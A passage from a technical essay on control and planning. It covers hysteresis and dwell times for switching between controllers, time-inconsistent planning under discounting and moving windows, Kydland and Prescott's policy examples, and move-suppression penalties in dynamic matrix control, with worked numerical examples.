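| 1.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.54 |

Without a margin, replanning a hundred times as often produced a hundred times as many switches but only a fifth more crashes, as the corridor calculation predicts for random noise. More than one vehicle in ten still crashed, so crashes don't require an opponent. Tuna and colleagues proved that a vehicle with enough room ahead never crashes because of noise if the errors stay below $s/2$, whatever the time step. For errors of up to 0.8, this would require a spacing of 1.6, but 1.5 was enough in practice.

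Large margins appear to have no drawback in these runs because the block never moves, so a vehicle loses nothing by sticking to its earlier choice. Tuna and colleagues warn that too large a margin can make a controller "obstinate rather than decisive" when conditions change. In the version with logic, a larger $\mu$ may also lengthen the time to reach a target. In the version with memory, raising $\mu$ or $M$ doesn't always increase the tolerance for noise, and Tuna and colleagues found no simple way to choose either value.

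### Switching among controllers

Engineers had used hysteresis to choose among controllers before anyone applied it to noisy choices between targets. In adaptive control, where the designer does not know the machine's exact properties, a supervisor can run several candidate models side by side. Each model has a score that adds up its prediction errors, so the scores never fall. The supervisor uses the controller for the model with the lowest score, but in the hysteresis switching that Stephen Morse, David Mayne and Graham Goodwin described in 1992, it changes controllers only when the current model's score exceeds the lowest by a fixed amount $h$.

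A fixed $h$ is a much smaller margin when the errors are measured in millimetres instead of metres. Scale-independent hysteresis instead switches only when the current score exceeds the lowest by a factor of $1 + h$, which has the same effect in any unit. The rule with $\mu$ works this way.

It also limits the total number of switches. Suppose the supervisor drops a model and later returns to it. When it was dropped, its score was at least $1+h$ times the lowest, and scores never fall, so by the time it has the lowest score again, the lowest score has risen by at least that factor. If the lowest score starts at $a > 0$ and never exceeds $b$, the supervisor can select each model at most

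$$1 + \frac{\ln(b/a)}{\ln(1+h)}$$

times. With two models, $h = 1$ and a lowest score that grows eightfold, there can be no more than seven switches, however long the machine runs. The argument fails if scores can fall again, as distances do when somebody carries the robot about.

*Robust supervisory control for uniting two output-feedback hybrid controllers with different objectives* (Sanfelice and Prieur, 2013) builds on this work. Its supervisor combines a controller that can bring the system near its target from far away with another that works only close to the target. The supervisor compares estimates and also uses a timer.

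A timer can also limit switching by enforcing a dwell time, a minimum time between switches. In the corridor, with errors of up to half a metre, any dwell time longer than a second is enough. A robot that sets off the wrong way from within half a metre of the midpoint will be more than half a metre past it before it can reconsider, and from there no error can mislead it. The drawback is that the robot ignores every change, however large, until the time is up. With a margin, it can respond to a large change at once but may ignore a small one indefinitely.

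A strict minimum is often more than stability requires. João Hespanha and Morse showed in 1999 that it is enough to limit switching on average. Suppose that all modes aim at the same target, that the active mode's score falls at a relative rate of at least $c$ per second, and that a switch can raise the score by at most a factor $m$, since the new mode may rate the same position as worse. After $N$ switches in $t$ seconds,

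$$V(t) \le m^N e^{-ct}\, V(0).$$

Now let $N \le N_0 + t/\tau_a$, which permits a burst of $N_0$ switches but on average only one every $\tau_a$ seconds. Substituting this gives

$$V(t) \le m^{N_0} e^{-(c - \ln m/\tau_a)\,t}\, V(0),$$

which shrinks to zero if

$$\tau_a > \frac{\ln m}{c}.$$

For example, if the score falls at a rate of 0.5 per second and a switch can multiply it by four, the switches must be at least 2.8 seconds apart on average. Faster switching may still be stable, but this argument no longer guarantees it. The condition also doesn't cover the choice between A and B, because at B the score for B is zero and the score for A is not, so no finite $m$ exists.

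If the noise has no upper limit, an unlucky reading can cross any margin, so guarantees have to be probabilistic. *Non-asymptotic Bounds of Learning-based Linear MPC With Input Constraints* (Lei, Siriya and colleagues, 2026) studies a controller that must learn how its machine behaves while random disturbances of unlimited size act on it. The controller switches between MPC and a simpler law that tries to bring the state to zero as quickly as the input limits allow. It switches to MPC when the predicted cost of the simpler law drops below one threshold, and back when the predicted cost of MPC reaches a higher one. Between the thresholds, it keeps its current mode. The paper proves bounds on the state that hold with high probability.

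### Robots, animals and people

Robot programmers have arrived at the same devices through practice. The package teb_local_planner, for the Robot Operating System (ROS), keeps several candidate routes that pass the obstacles on different sides and follows the best one. According to ROS's *Changelog for package teb_local_planner*, release 0.3.1 in April 2016 added hysteresis to the comparison between a new route and the previously selected one. The setting, selection_cost_hysteresis, multiplies the current route's cost before the comparison. At a value of 0.8, a new route's cost must be 20 per cent lower to replace the current one, which corresponds to $\mu = 1.25$.

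In July 2018, the developer added a dwell time through a setting called switching_blocking_period. Until the period has passed, the planner may not switch to a route that passes the obstacles differently. A user on the ROS forum had complained about constant switching and suggested that the robot change its route only when the current one became impassable, but the developer replied that this would take more effort. Another user later recommended the hysteresis setting for routes of nearly equal cost.

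According to ROS's release notes, the blocking period "might reduce oscillations in some scenarios". It defaults to zero so that existing robots keep their old behaviour, and the default settings of 2016 also left route selection much as it had been. A robot running on the defaults therefore has little protection from oscillation. Another ROS option, selection_prefer_initial_plan, gives a discount to routes that pass the obstacles in the same way as the initial plan. This is a bias rather than hysteresis, because the discount does not depend on which route the robot is following.

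Animals face a choice of this kind whenever they are both hungry and thirsty. Suppose food and water are two minutes' walk apart. Eating reduces the food deficit by a net four units a minute, and drinking does the same for the water deficit. Otherwise, each deficit grows by one unit a minute. The animal leaves for the other place only when the other deficit is larger by $m$ units. Each meal or drink then lasts $2m/5$ minutes and reduces the sum of the two deficits by $1.2m$ units, while each walk adds four. If $m$ is below 3.3, both deficits grow without limit although food and water are plentiful. If $m$ is close to zero, the animal always goes to serve the larger deficit and spends nearly all its time walking.

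Biologists have proposed mechanisms that would produce such a margin. In Tony Ludlow's models from the 1970s, the active drive inhibits the others, so an animal that is eating switches to drinking only when its thirst exceeds its hunger by more than a slight amount. Alasdair Houston and colleagues studied positive feedback, in which an activity strengthens its own motivation. James Marshall and colleagues (2015) added inhibition between the two drives to a positive-feedback model and found that it made the model animal more efficient by reducing wasteful switches. These models show that a margin can be beneficial, but not how large a margin real animals use.

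People can keep the margin after it stops being useful. Matthew Warburton and colleagues reported in 2024 that people making reaching movements kept passing an obstacle on the side they had used before, even when the other side had become the better one. Similarly, if the corridor robot's owner replaced its noisy sensor with a perfect one but left $\mu$ at 2, the robot could still walk up to 41 per cent further than necessary.

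## Time inconsistency without new information

A robot with a perfect sensor can still reverse its plan. The corridor robot whose 12-second window hid the ramp at A always knew its exact position, yet it turned round every second. A switching margin would have stopped the turning, but not always with the robot heading for the right destination. Suppose the robot starts at $x = -1$. With $\mu = 1.3$ it takes one step towards A, discovers the ramp, turns and goes to B, using 13 units of energy. With $\mu = 2$ it carries on to A and climbs the ramp, using 17. The best plan used 11. A margin limits how often the robot turns, but the robot still evaluates the same future differently from one second to the next.

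### When the rest of a plan stays optimal

If everything happens as predicted, replanning partway through an optimal plan can find another plan of equal cost but not one of lower cost. Let the original plan cover steps 0 to $T$, with a total cost that is again the sum of a cost $g$ for each step and a final cost $h$. No other plan from the same starting point has a lower total. The agent follows this plan to time $t$. If some other sequence of inputs from there had a lower cost than the rest of the plan, the agent could have planned from the start to follow the original plan up to $t$ and that sequence afterward. The combined plan would have the same cost over the first $t$ steps and a lower cost after them, so the original plan would not have been optimal.

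This is the proof of Bellman's principle of optimality. It also works when events are random, provided the plan specifies what to do after each possible event. The expected cost is the sum of the branches' costs weighted by their probabilities, so a lower-cost continuation in one branch would have reduced the expected cost of the whole plan.

The proof relies on three assumptions. First, the agent at time $t$ must weigh the remaining steps, up to the same end date, as it did at the start. Discounting and moving windows can violate this assumption. Second, replacing the later steps must not change the earlier ones, though it can do so through other people's expectations. Third, an improvement in one branch must improve the total, which may not hold under some measures of risk.

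### Weights that shift with the present

Many agents count a reward for less the longer they must wait for it. Write $d^k_t$ for the weight that an agent at time $k$ gives to a reward at time $t$. The agent then ranks plans by

$$V_k = \sum_{t \ge k} d^k_t\, r_t .$$

In 1955 the economist Robert Strotz asked when somebody who keeps reconsidering a plan of this kind will stick to it. He assumed that the weight on a reward depends only on how far away the reward is. He found that the successive plans agree only if the weight falls exponentially, by the same proportion for each further day of waiting, as *Management of a Capital Stock by Strotz's Naive Planner* (Tyson, 2007) recounts. The planner's tastes may still vary with the date. He can look forward to champagne on his birthday, for example, and remain consistent as long as his enthusiasm for it doesn't change as the day approaches.

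Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, dropped the assumption about distance and let the weights change with the agent's age in any way at all. They proved that an agent keeps to its plans in every environment exactly when, for each $k$, there is a number $\alpha_k$ such that

$$d^k_t = \alpha_k\, d^1_t \qquad \text{for all } t \ge k.$$

Multiplying every weight by the same positive number leaves the ranking of plans unchanged, which proves one half of the result. For the other half, if the agent's earlier and later selves disagree about the relative weight of two dates, there is a pair of rewards, a smaller one on the first date and a larger one on the second, between which the two selves choose differently.

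If the weight depends only on distance, so that $d^k_t = w_{t-k}$, the agent compares dates $t$ and $t+1$ by the ratio $w_t / w_{t-1}$ at time 1 and by $w_{t-1}/w_{t-2}$ at time 2. Time consistency requires these ratios to be equal for every $t$, so each weight is a fixed fraction of the one before, which is Strotz's result.

Lattimore and Hutter cite the finding that many people prefer \$110 in 31 days to \$100 in 30 days, but a month later would rather have \$100 today than \$110 tomorrow. Hyperbolic weights, $w_n = 1/(1 + \kappa n)$ for a delay of $n$ days, reproduce this pattern for any $\kappa$ above 0.1 per day. With $\kappa = 0.2$, the \$100 is initially worth 14.3 and the \$110 is worth 15.3. Four days before the \$100 is due, they are worth 55.6 and 55.0, so the person now prefers the \$100.

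A moving window gives a weight of 1 to each of the next $H$ steps and 0 to everything later, so it also fails the test. A fixed end date passes, and Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018) use one for this reason in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, but the designer must know in advance how long the agent will run. Hutter (2006) avoids this requirement in *General Discounting versus Average Reward* by giving a reward at time $t$ the weight $1/(t(t+1))$, whatever the agent's age. Half of the total weight still ahead of an agent at step $k$ then lies in roughly the next $k$ steps. The agent looks about 10 steps ahead at step 10 and about 100 steps ahead at step 100, yet its plans never conflict.

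A controller with a moving window can also avoid time inconsistency if the final term $h$ gives the true cost of everything beyond the window. The corridor robot would not have set off for A if its $h$ had included the 8 units for the ramp.

### Always one step from the reward

Lattimore and Hutter show how badly an agent with a moving window can do. At each step, the agent can move up or right. Moving up at step $t$ earns a reward of $t/(t+1)$ and ends all further rewards. Moving right earns nothing but keeps the choice open. The agent counts only rewards from the current step and the next one.

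At step 1 it can have $1/2$ now or $2/3$ at the next step, so it moves right and intends to move up afterwards. At step 2 it can have $2/3$ now or $3/4$ at the next step, so it moves right again. It always intends to collect the reward at the next step, so it never earns anything.

A longer window doesn't help. With any $H$ above 1, the best reward in view is always at the last step of the window, and the window moves forward with the agent, so the agent keeps waiting. An agent that counted only the current step would have no reason to wait and would collect $1/2$, more than an agent with any longer moving window. An agent that reduces each step's weight by a tenth, $d^k_t = 0.9^t$, compares values of 0.45, 0.54, 0.547 and 0.525 for the first four steps. The third value is the highest, so the agent moves up at the third step and earns $3/4$.

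No observer would see this agent dither, because it moves steadily right. Its plan also looks the same at every step if one writes it down as "right, then up". The change appears only when one attaches dates to the moves, since the agent at step 1 plans to move up at step 2 and the agent at step 2 plans to move up at step 3. (An overseer who approves plans only for what they will achieve in a short period ahead could impose the same weights on an agent that has none of its own.)

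*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) reports similar procrastination in a simulation. The agent could take a reward of 4 at any step, or make six moves in a row, earning nothing for the first five and 1,000 for the sixth. It knew the environment perfectly, used hyperbolic weights with $\kappa = 1.8$, and planned ten steps ahead with a search that randomly samples possible futures. At each of 200 steps, it planned to take the 4 now and start the six moves at the next step. It earned 792, while always making the six moves would have earned 33,000.

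Lamont and colleagues attribute the procrastination to hyperbolic discounting, but their formula doesn't support that at this value of $\kappa$. A reward of 1,000 after a five-step wait is worth $1000/10 = 100$, while the plan with a delay is worth only $4 + 1000/11.8 \approx 89$, so an exact planner would have started at once. It would procrastinate only if $\kappa$ were above about 8. The random search probably undervalued the distant reward, since few sampled futures contain six correct moves in a row. The same program also ignored the large reward under exponential weights of $0.4^n$, although those weights made it worth 10.2, against 6.7 for taking the small reward every time. The run shows an agent deferring the same intention 200 times, but the approximate planner may have contributed as much as the discounting.

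### Promises that others have acted on

Suppose a government would rather that nobody built houses on a flood plain. If people build there, they gain 3 units from the location, unprotected houses will suffer 10 units of flood damage, and a levee costs 6. The government's best plan is to announce that it will never build a levee, because people who believe this stay away. But if houses go up anyway, a levee is cheaper than the flood damage, so the government builds it. People foresee this and move in, and society ends up 3 units worse off than with an empty plain.

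The flood plain example comes from Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), though the numbers here are only illustrative. They also give the example of patents, where a government promises inventors a monopoly so that they will invent, but once the invention exists, everyone else would gain if the government withdrew the protection. In both cases the government's aims stay the same and it knows exactly what its actions will do. Kydland and Prescott stress that the policymaker takes the whole future into account at every date, so short-sightedness is not the cause either.

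What fails is the assumption that replacing the later steps of a plan leaves the earlier ones alone. People choose their early actions with the later steps in mind. For two periods, let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the government's policies, $a_1 = A_1(p_1, p_2)$ and $a_2 = A_2(a_1, p_1, p_2)$ the actions of the public, and $S$ the social objective. A government that waits until period 2 to choose $p_2$ takes $a_1$ as given and solves

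$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial a_2}\frac{\partial A_2}{\partial p_2} + \frac{\partial S}{\partial p_2} = 0.$$

For the plan that is best at the outset, the left side contains one more term:

$$\frac{\partial A_1}{\partial p_2}\left(\frac{\partial S}{\partial a_1} + \frac{\partial S}{\partial a_2}\frac{\partial A_2}{\partial a_1}\right).$$

The term measures how the expectation of $p_2$ affects people's behaviour in period 1. By period 2 that behaviour is in the past, so the government has no reason to include the term.

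Their best-known application is inflation. In the model, unemployment falls below its natural rate only when inflation is higher than people expected. Suppose the natural rate is 6 per cent and each point of unexpected inflation lowers unemployment by one point. If the government minimizes unemployment plus one eighth of the square of inflation, its best choice when it acts is 4 per cent inflation, whatever people expect.

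| Case | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Unemployment | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government promises zero and keeps its word | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| The government promises zero and surprises everyone | 0 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| People see the surprise coming | 4 | 4 | 6 | 8 |

The temptation to cut the loss from 6 to 4 leaves the country with a loss of 8. The last row assumes that people forecast correctly, and Kydland and Prescott concede that economists still disputed this. They argue that choosing the best action at each date is unreliable even if people can predict policy only partly.

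Replanning can also become unstable here. A government may estimate how people behave, choose the best policy for that estimate, find that people have adapted to the policy, and estimate again. In most of the cases Kydland and Prescott tried, this loop settled on a policy that was consistent but worse than a fixed rule. In others, it never settled, and attempts to stabilize the economy made the economy less stable.

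### Averages over the worst cases

A cautious planner may give more weight to bad outcomes than to the average outcome. *Conditional value at risk* at the 50 per cent level is the average loss over the worst half of the possibilities. A planner that minimizes it can reverse its plan after an event that the plan had allowed for.

Suppose a robot has to use a lift that is out of order one day in four, which delays the delivery by 20 minutes whatever the robot does. On the other days it must choose between a detour, which always costs 10 minutes, and a crowded hall, which costs 12 minutes one time in three and nothing otherwise. In the morning, before the robot knows about the lift, there are four equally likely cases:

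| Plan for days when the lift works | Delays in the four cases | Average of the worst half |
|---|---|---|
| Detour | 20, 10, 10, 10 | 15 |
| Hall | 20, 12, 0, 0 | 16 |

So the robot plans to take the detour. It reaches the lift and finds it working, which leaves three equally likely cases. The detour still adds 10 minutes in each case, while the hall adds 12, 0 and 0. The worst half is now one and a half cases, so the hall's average delay over that half is $12/1.5 = 8$ minutes, and the robot goes through the hall instead.

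Finding that the lift works is information, but the morning's plan already specified what to do in that event. The reversal occurs because the weight of a case depends on which other cases are still possible. In the morning, the case of a clear hall fell outside the worst half and had no weight, but at the lift it makes up a third of the worst half. A planner that minimized the ordinary average would choose the hall both times.

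Working backwards and applying the measure again at each stage restores consistency. The robot then plans to use the hall from the start and values the day at $(20 + 8)/2 = 14$ minutes. But the owner asked about the average delay over the worst half of such days, which is 16 minutes, so the consistent planner is minimizing a different quantity.

### Foresight, locks and their price

An agent can respond to its time inconsistency in different ways. A *naive* agent assumes at each step that it will carry out its current plan. A *sophisticated* agent predicts what its later selves will do and chooses the best step given that prediction. A *precommitted* agent removes its later selves' freedom to choose. Lattimore and Hutter give a small example in which all three behave differently.

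At step 1 the agent can take a reward of 4 and stop, or take 1 and go on. If it goes on, at step 2 it can take 3 and stop, or take 1 and then 3 at step 3. Its first self weights rewards at the three steps by 2, 1 and 2. Its second self weights rewards at the two remaining steps by 3 and 1, so it values stopping at 9 and going on at 6, and it stops.

| Response | Rewards | Value to the first self |
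|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1, 3 | 5 |
| Sophisticated | 4 | 8 |
| Precommitted | 1, 1, 3 | 9 |

The naive agent goes on because it expects 9, but it gets 5. This mistake adds no planning effort, and with mild inconsistency it may reduce rewards only a little. But the agent can end up with an outcome that none of its selves wanted, as the agent that always moved right did. It also won't accept even a small loss to get a lock, because it sees no need for one.

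The sophisticated agent has to know all its future weights, and even then there may be more than one answer. In the problem with the moving two-step window, the self at step 1 does better to wait for $2/3$ if the self at step 2 will move up, but takes $1/2$ if the self at step 2 will wait, because its window then contains nothing else. Both patterns are self-consistent, but they earn different amounts. Sophistication also doesn't help the government with the flood plain, because the problem there comes from everyone predicting the later decision correctly.

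A lock secures the full 9, so compared with sophistication it is worth at most 1 unit to the first self. Against this stands whatever the agent loses when something unforeseen happens. Say there is a probability $q$ that the path closes after step 1, which leaves a precommitted agent with the single reward of 1, worth 2 units. Its expected value is $9 - 7q$, and taking the 4 at once is better if $q$ exceeds one in seven. For governments the lock is often a law, such as a ban on building in the flood plain or a patent of fixed length, and it will bind even when circumstances change enough that nobody would still choose it. (Philosophers also discuss resolute choice, in which an agent keeps to its plan without any lock.)

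It is hard to tell how many people are sophisticated. David Laibson argued in 1997 that savers constrain their own future choices, citing their large holdings of houses, pensions and other assets that are hard to sell. Tyson replies that people have other reasons for buying houses, and that employers and governments may have designed retirement schemes to steer people who would never have constrained themselves. He complains that economists made sophistication their standard assumption without properly weighing it against naivety, and suspects that real behaviour combines the two.

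### Where rolling plans do well

Inconsistent plans can still produce good behaviour. Economists have studied rolling plans for growing economies since Steven Goldman's work in 1968. *Adaptive Rolling Plans Are Good* (Maćkowiak, 2010) analyses a version in which a planner makes the best two-period plan that returns the economy to its current capital stock, carries out only the first period, and then plans again.

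Suppose a stock of $x$ produces an output of $4\sqrt{x}$, the planner divides the output between consumption and the next period's stock, and utility is the logarithm of consumption. The highest consumption the economy can sustain is 4, with a stock of 4. From a stock of 1, the planner plans to invest 1.54 in the first period and run the stock back down to 1 in the second. In the second period, it makes a new plan and invests 2.02 instead. The stock then rises to 2.42 and 2.74 and approaches 4, with the remaining gap shrinking by about a fifth each period once the stock is close to 4. The economy keeps growing only because the planner never carries out the second period of any plan.

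Maćkowiak proved that in a wide class of economies with many goods, rolling plans of this kind approach the best steady state so fast that the total utility lost along the way is finite. Venkatesh Bala and colleagues had shown this for a single good in 1991, and Michael Kaganovich had proved convergence for many goods in 1996. The proofs depend on diminishing returns and on the requirement to restore the stock. Without that requirement, every two-period plan would use up everything by the end of its second period. The planner would replan before then, but in the example it would still invest only a third of output each time, and the stock would settle near 1.8 instead of 4. Like the term $h$ in a controller's objective, the requirement is a substitute for planning beyond the end of the window.

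Short windows may also have advantages. *A theory of rolling horizon decision making* (1991) argues that they are useful largely because forecasts cost money. Dawid's *Long Horizon versus Short Horizon Planning in Dynamic Optimization Problems* compares planners that look two periods ahead with planners that look ahead forever. The two-period planner approaches the steady state without swings when utility depends only on consumption and the planner knows how much each level of capital will produce. Swings can appear when either planner has to estimate production from its current situation. If people also value the capital stock for its own sake, the two-period planner may achieve higher utility than the other, because errors in the estimate have less time to build up.

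Chess programs have also long planned with a moving window, searching a limited number of moves ahead and then scoring the position they reach. Hutter accepts that this can work in practice. Lattimore and Hutter have the impression that serious inconsistency is rare in such programs, though they did not measure it. This is presumably because few games repeatedly offer a slightly larger prize for waiting one more move.

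They did prove a limit on the damage. Let $D_{k,j}$ be the sum of the absolute differences between the weights that selves $k$ and $j$ give to the steps still ahead of both, and let all rewards lie between 0 and 1. By the first self's weights, a naive agent then loses at most

$$\varepsilon + D_{1,t} + \sum_{k=1}^{t-1} D_{k,k+1}$$

compared with the first self's best plan, where $t$ is the time from which that plan has no more than $\varepsilon$ still to earn. For example, let the weights fall by a tenth at each step and let the agent ignore everything more than 50 steps away. It can lose at most about 0.09, out of a possible 9. If the agent looks only ten steps ahead, the bound rises to about 4.1, out of a possible 5.9, which is a much weaker guarantee.

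## Penalties on control moves in model predictive control

A refinery controller mostly sets quantities, such as how far to open a fuel valve, rather than choosing between destinations, so a new plan can differ from the last by a little or a lot. Instead of using a switching margin, process engineers usually add a term to the controller's objective that penalizes changes in the input.

### Dynamic matrix control

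This penalty has long been part of dynamic matrix control (DMC), one of the first forms of MPC. Charles Cutler, an engineer at Shell, set out the main ideas of DMC in a 1969 thesis proposal. *Origins of Dynamic Matrix Control* (Skogestad and Adams, 2025) recounts that he got to test them in 1973, when a strike at Shell's New Orleans refinery kept him locked inside for three or four months. He and Brian Ramaker presented the method publicly in 1979, and most large refineries still use it.

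DMC needs no physical theory of the plant. Engineers raise one input by a unit and record the output at regular intervals until it settles. If the plant is roughly linear, the effect of any series of moves is a sum of scaled and delayed copies of this response. At each step the controller forecasts the output, shifts the forecast to agree with the latest measurement, and chooses the next $M$ moves to minimize

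$$J_t = \sum_{i=1}^{P} \big(r - \hat y_{t+i|t}\big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=0}^{M-1} \big(\Delta u_{t+j|t}\big)^2 .$$

Here $r$ is the target, $\hat y_{t+i|t}$ is the output forecast for time $t+i$, and $\Delta u_{t+j|t}$ is the planned change in the input between steps $t+j-1$ and $t+j$. The first sum is the tracking error over the window. The second is *move suppression*, and $\lambda$ is its weight.

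*Dynamic matrix control method*, the 1982 patent by Prett, Ramaker and Cutler, describes using DMC on a catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. Every two minutes the controller plans 15 moves for each of four inputs but makes only the first move for each.

### What the weight does

Suppose the output settles within one step and rises by $g$ for each unit of input, but the model puts this gain at 1. A controller that plans a single move to remove an error $e$ minimizes $(e - \Delta u)^2 + \lambda\,\Delta u^2$, so it moves by $e/(1+\lambda)$. The error that remains is

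$$\left(1 - \frac{g}{1+\lambda}\right) e .$$

With $\lambda = 0$ and a correct model, the error disappears in one step. But if the true gain is 2, each step reverses the sign of the error without shrinking it, and the plant cycles forever. With $\lambda = 0.5$, this doesn't happen until the true gain reaches three times the modelled gain. However, the controller corrects errors more slowly, and even with a correct model a third of the error remains after each step. Garcia and Morshedi (1986), in *Quadratic Programming Solution of Dynamic Matrix Control (QDMC)*, likewise equate a larger penalty with a lower controller gain and more tolerance for model errors.

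The weight also makes the plan less sensitive to small errors in the data. Two moves a few seconds apart have nearly the same effect on a slow process, so a large push followed by a large pull looks almost like no move at all. Tiny errors can then change the computed moves enormously. The *condition number* of the equations, the ratio of their largest eigenvalue $\mu_{\max}$ to their smallest $\mu_{\min}$, limits how much they can magnify an error. Move suppression adds $\lambda$ to every eigenvalue, which gives

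$$\kappa = \frac{\mu_{\max} + \lambda}{\mu_{\min} + \lambda}.$$

*Move Suppression Calculation for Well-Conditioned MPC* (Short, 2016) gives a formula for the penalty weight that produces a chosen condition number $C$: $\lambda = (\mu_{\max} - C\mu_{\min})/(C-1)$, where $\mu_{\max}$ and $\mu_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest eigenvalues without the penalty. In one example, the process takes about 15 minutes to settle and the controller plans six moves eight seconds apart. The eigenvalues run from 0.000045 to 431, so the condition number without a penalty is about 9.6 million. A weight of 0.86 reduces it to 500.

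Short compared this weight with 0.43, the value from an older approximate formula, in simulations with a wrong model or a noisy sensor. The table shows how far the moves and the output departed from their undisturbed course, relative to its size:

| Simulated fault | Moves, $\lambda = 0.43$ | Moves, $\lambda = 0.86$ | Output, $\lambda = 0.43$ | Output, $\lambda = 0.86$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain 10% higher than modelled | 6.6% | 3.5% | 3.7% | 3.8% |
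| Response 10% slower than modelled | 9.8% | 5.0% | 4.6% | 4.5% |
| Sensor noise (variance 0.05) | 69% | 33% | 1.7% | 1.5% |

Doubling the weight roughly halved the disturbance to the moves but made almost no difference to the output. It also improved stability only slightly. The true gain could rise to 2.22 times the modelled gain before the loop became unstable, compared with 2.18 times under the smaller weight.

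### Tuning by trial and error

Most engineers find the weights by guessing, simulating and adjusting. Gous (2011), in *A systematic approach to the tuning of multivariable Dynamic Matrix Control (DMC)*, asked eight control engineers to tune the same two controllers without telling them what counted as good behaviour. For one input of a distillation column, their settings ranged from 0.02 to 100. The objective contains the square of this setting, so the largest $\lambda$ was 25 million times the smallest. The engineers agreed more closely on a reactor, but their settings for one input still ranged from 1 to 20.

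A weight has no natural scale because it depends on the units of the input and output. Its effect also levels off as it increases. In one of Gous's examples, raising a setting from 1 to 5 slowed the input far more than raising it from 9 to 13. When one input slows down, the others that affect the same output have to move more to compensate. Garcia and Morshedi used settings of 15, 25 and 30 for the three zones of a furnace. They advise adjusting such values on the running plant, based on how jagged the operators will let the movements be and how inaccurate the model is.

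Short's formula removes some of the guesswork, but someone still has to choose $C$. Gous reports complaints that the older formula, which is also meant to give a condition number of 500, makes controllers too aggressive. Short found that it underestimates the weight needed to reach that number, sometimes by half. Engineers also have a reason to prefer heavy weights because, as Gous remarks, a sluggish controller is easier to excuse than one that has started a cycle on the plant.

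### Smooth plans and steady plans

Designers can also forbid some moves. In *move blocking*, a plan may change the input only at certain steps and must hold it constant in between. Garcia and Morshedi's furnace controller predicted 30 half-minute steps ahead but planned only three moves. In their experience, setting the later moves to zero makes the loop more stable. It also leaves fewer unknowns to solve for.

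Blocking restricts the moves within a plan, but the next plan can still differ, and blocking can even force it to. Suppose a plan made at noon can change the valve setting only at noon and 2 pm. When the controller replans at 1 pm, the permitted times are 1 pm and 3 pm, so it has to abandon a change it had planned for 2 pm, although nothing unforeseen has happened.

Move suppression has the same limitation, since it compares neighbouring steps of one plan. A *deviation penalty* compares the new plan with the previous plan for the same future steps:

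$$D_t = \sum_{k} \big(u_{t+k|t} - u_{t+k|t-1}\big)^2 .$$

Suppose a fuel valve is 50 per cent open at noon, and the plan is to open it by one point an hour, to 51 at 1 pm and 60 at 10 pm. Before 1 pm a new forecast arrives, and the new plan closes the valve by one point an hour, to 49 at 1 pm and 40 at 10 pm. Each plan contains ten moves of one point, so the sum of squared moves is 10 in both. But the two plans differ by 2 points at 1 pm and by 20 points at 10 pm, which makes $D_t = 1{,}540$. If the forecast keeps changing back and forth, the valve will hardly move while the planned evening setting swings by about 20 points. This would cause much more trouble for a supplier who has to deliver the evening's fuel than for the operator at the valve.

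Conversely, a plan that alternates between 40 and 60 every hour has a large sum of squared moves, but $D_t$ is zero if the controller never revises the plan.

When the old plan is still the best one, a deviation penalty costs nothing, whereas move suppression charges for every planned move and so distorts even an ideal plan. But when the forecast changes for good reason, a deviation penalty makes the plan take several revisions to catch up. (Planners that work with lists of actions can apply a similar penalty by counting the actions that change.)

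### Squared and absolute penalties

The form of the penalty matters as well as its weight. Let $p$ be the previous input and $r$ the input that would be best if moving were free. With a squared penalty, the controller minimizes $(u-r)^2 + \lambda(u-p)^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$u = \frac{r + \lambda p}{1+\lambda}.$$

The input always moves by a fraction $1/(1+\lambda)$ of the gap between $p$ and $r$. With $p = 50$, $r = 60$ and $\lambda = 4$, it goes to 52, then 53.6, then 54.9, and takes 11 steps to come within one point of 60. If $r$ were only 50.5, the input would still move, to 50.1.

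With an absolute penalty, the controller minimizes $(u-r)^2 + \lambda|u-p|$. If $u$ is above $p$, the derivative is $2(u-r) + \lambda$, which is zero at $u = r - \lambda/2$. This solution is valid only if it really lies above $p$, so $r$ must exceed $p$ by more than $\lambda/2$. The same reasoning applies below $p$, and therefore

$$u = \begin{cases} r - \lambda/2 & \text{if } r - p > \lambda/2,\\ p & \text{if } |r-p| \le \lambda/2,\\ r + \lambda/2 & \text{if } r - p < -\lambda/2. \end{cases}$$

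The middle case is a dead zone. With $\lambda = 4$ the input ignores any gap of up to 2 points. When $r$ jumps from 50 to 60, the input goes straight to 58 and stays there. This is hysteresis for a continuous quantity, because where the input settles depends on where it was before. (A fixed charge for any move, large or small, would also create a dead zone, but the input would then jump all the way to $r$.)

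A longer window shrinks the dead zone. If $r$ stays constant for $N$ steps, the objective counts the move penalty once and the error $N$ times, so the zone extends $\lambda/(2N)$ on either side. With ten steps and the same weight, the input would not move for gaps of up to 0.2 points, instead of 2.

Both forms occur in DMC. Gous describes a separate calculation that sets the final values of the inputs before the controller plans the moves. If engineers label an input "Min Move" in this calculation, its objective penalizes the absolute size of that input's total movement.

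### When the disturbance is real

A penalty on moves applies whether the controller is responding to noise or to a real disturbance. Gous notes that heavier move suppression makes a controller slower to reject disturbances. With a squared penalty, the controller delays the same fraction of its correction whether the disturbance is small or dangerously large.

A controller can make up some of the delay by acting early, which DMC can do by including the predicted effect of a measured disturbance in its forecast. The trade magazine Control Global describes the loss of a feed pump under Cutler's first controller, when the temperature at the furnace inlet fell by 75 degrees in ten minutes. The controller adjusted the fuel in advance, and the outlet temperature fell by only 2 or 3 degrees. With a conventional PID controller, which corrects errors after they appear, it would normally have fallen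 by an estimated 25 to 30 degrees.

Nobody can measure every disturbance in advance, so engineers also change the rule itself. The weight can fall when the gap is large, or a hard limit on each move can replace the penalty. In the table the input starts at 50. The middle columns show its response when the best input jumps to 60. The last column shows its standard deviation when the best input is 49 or 51 at random at each step:

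| Rule | After 1 step | After 5 steps | Deviation under flicker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared penalty, $\lambda = 4$ | 52 | 56.7 | 0.33 |
| Squared penalty, $\lambda = 4$, but 0.25 for gaps above 5 | 58 | 59.2 | 0.33 |
| Absolute penalty, $\lambda = 4$ | 58 | 58 | 0 |
| No penalty, at most 3 points per step | 53 | 60 | 1 |

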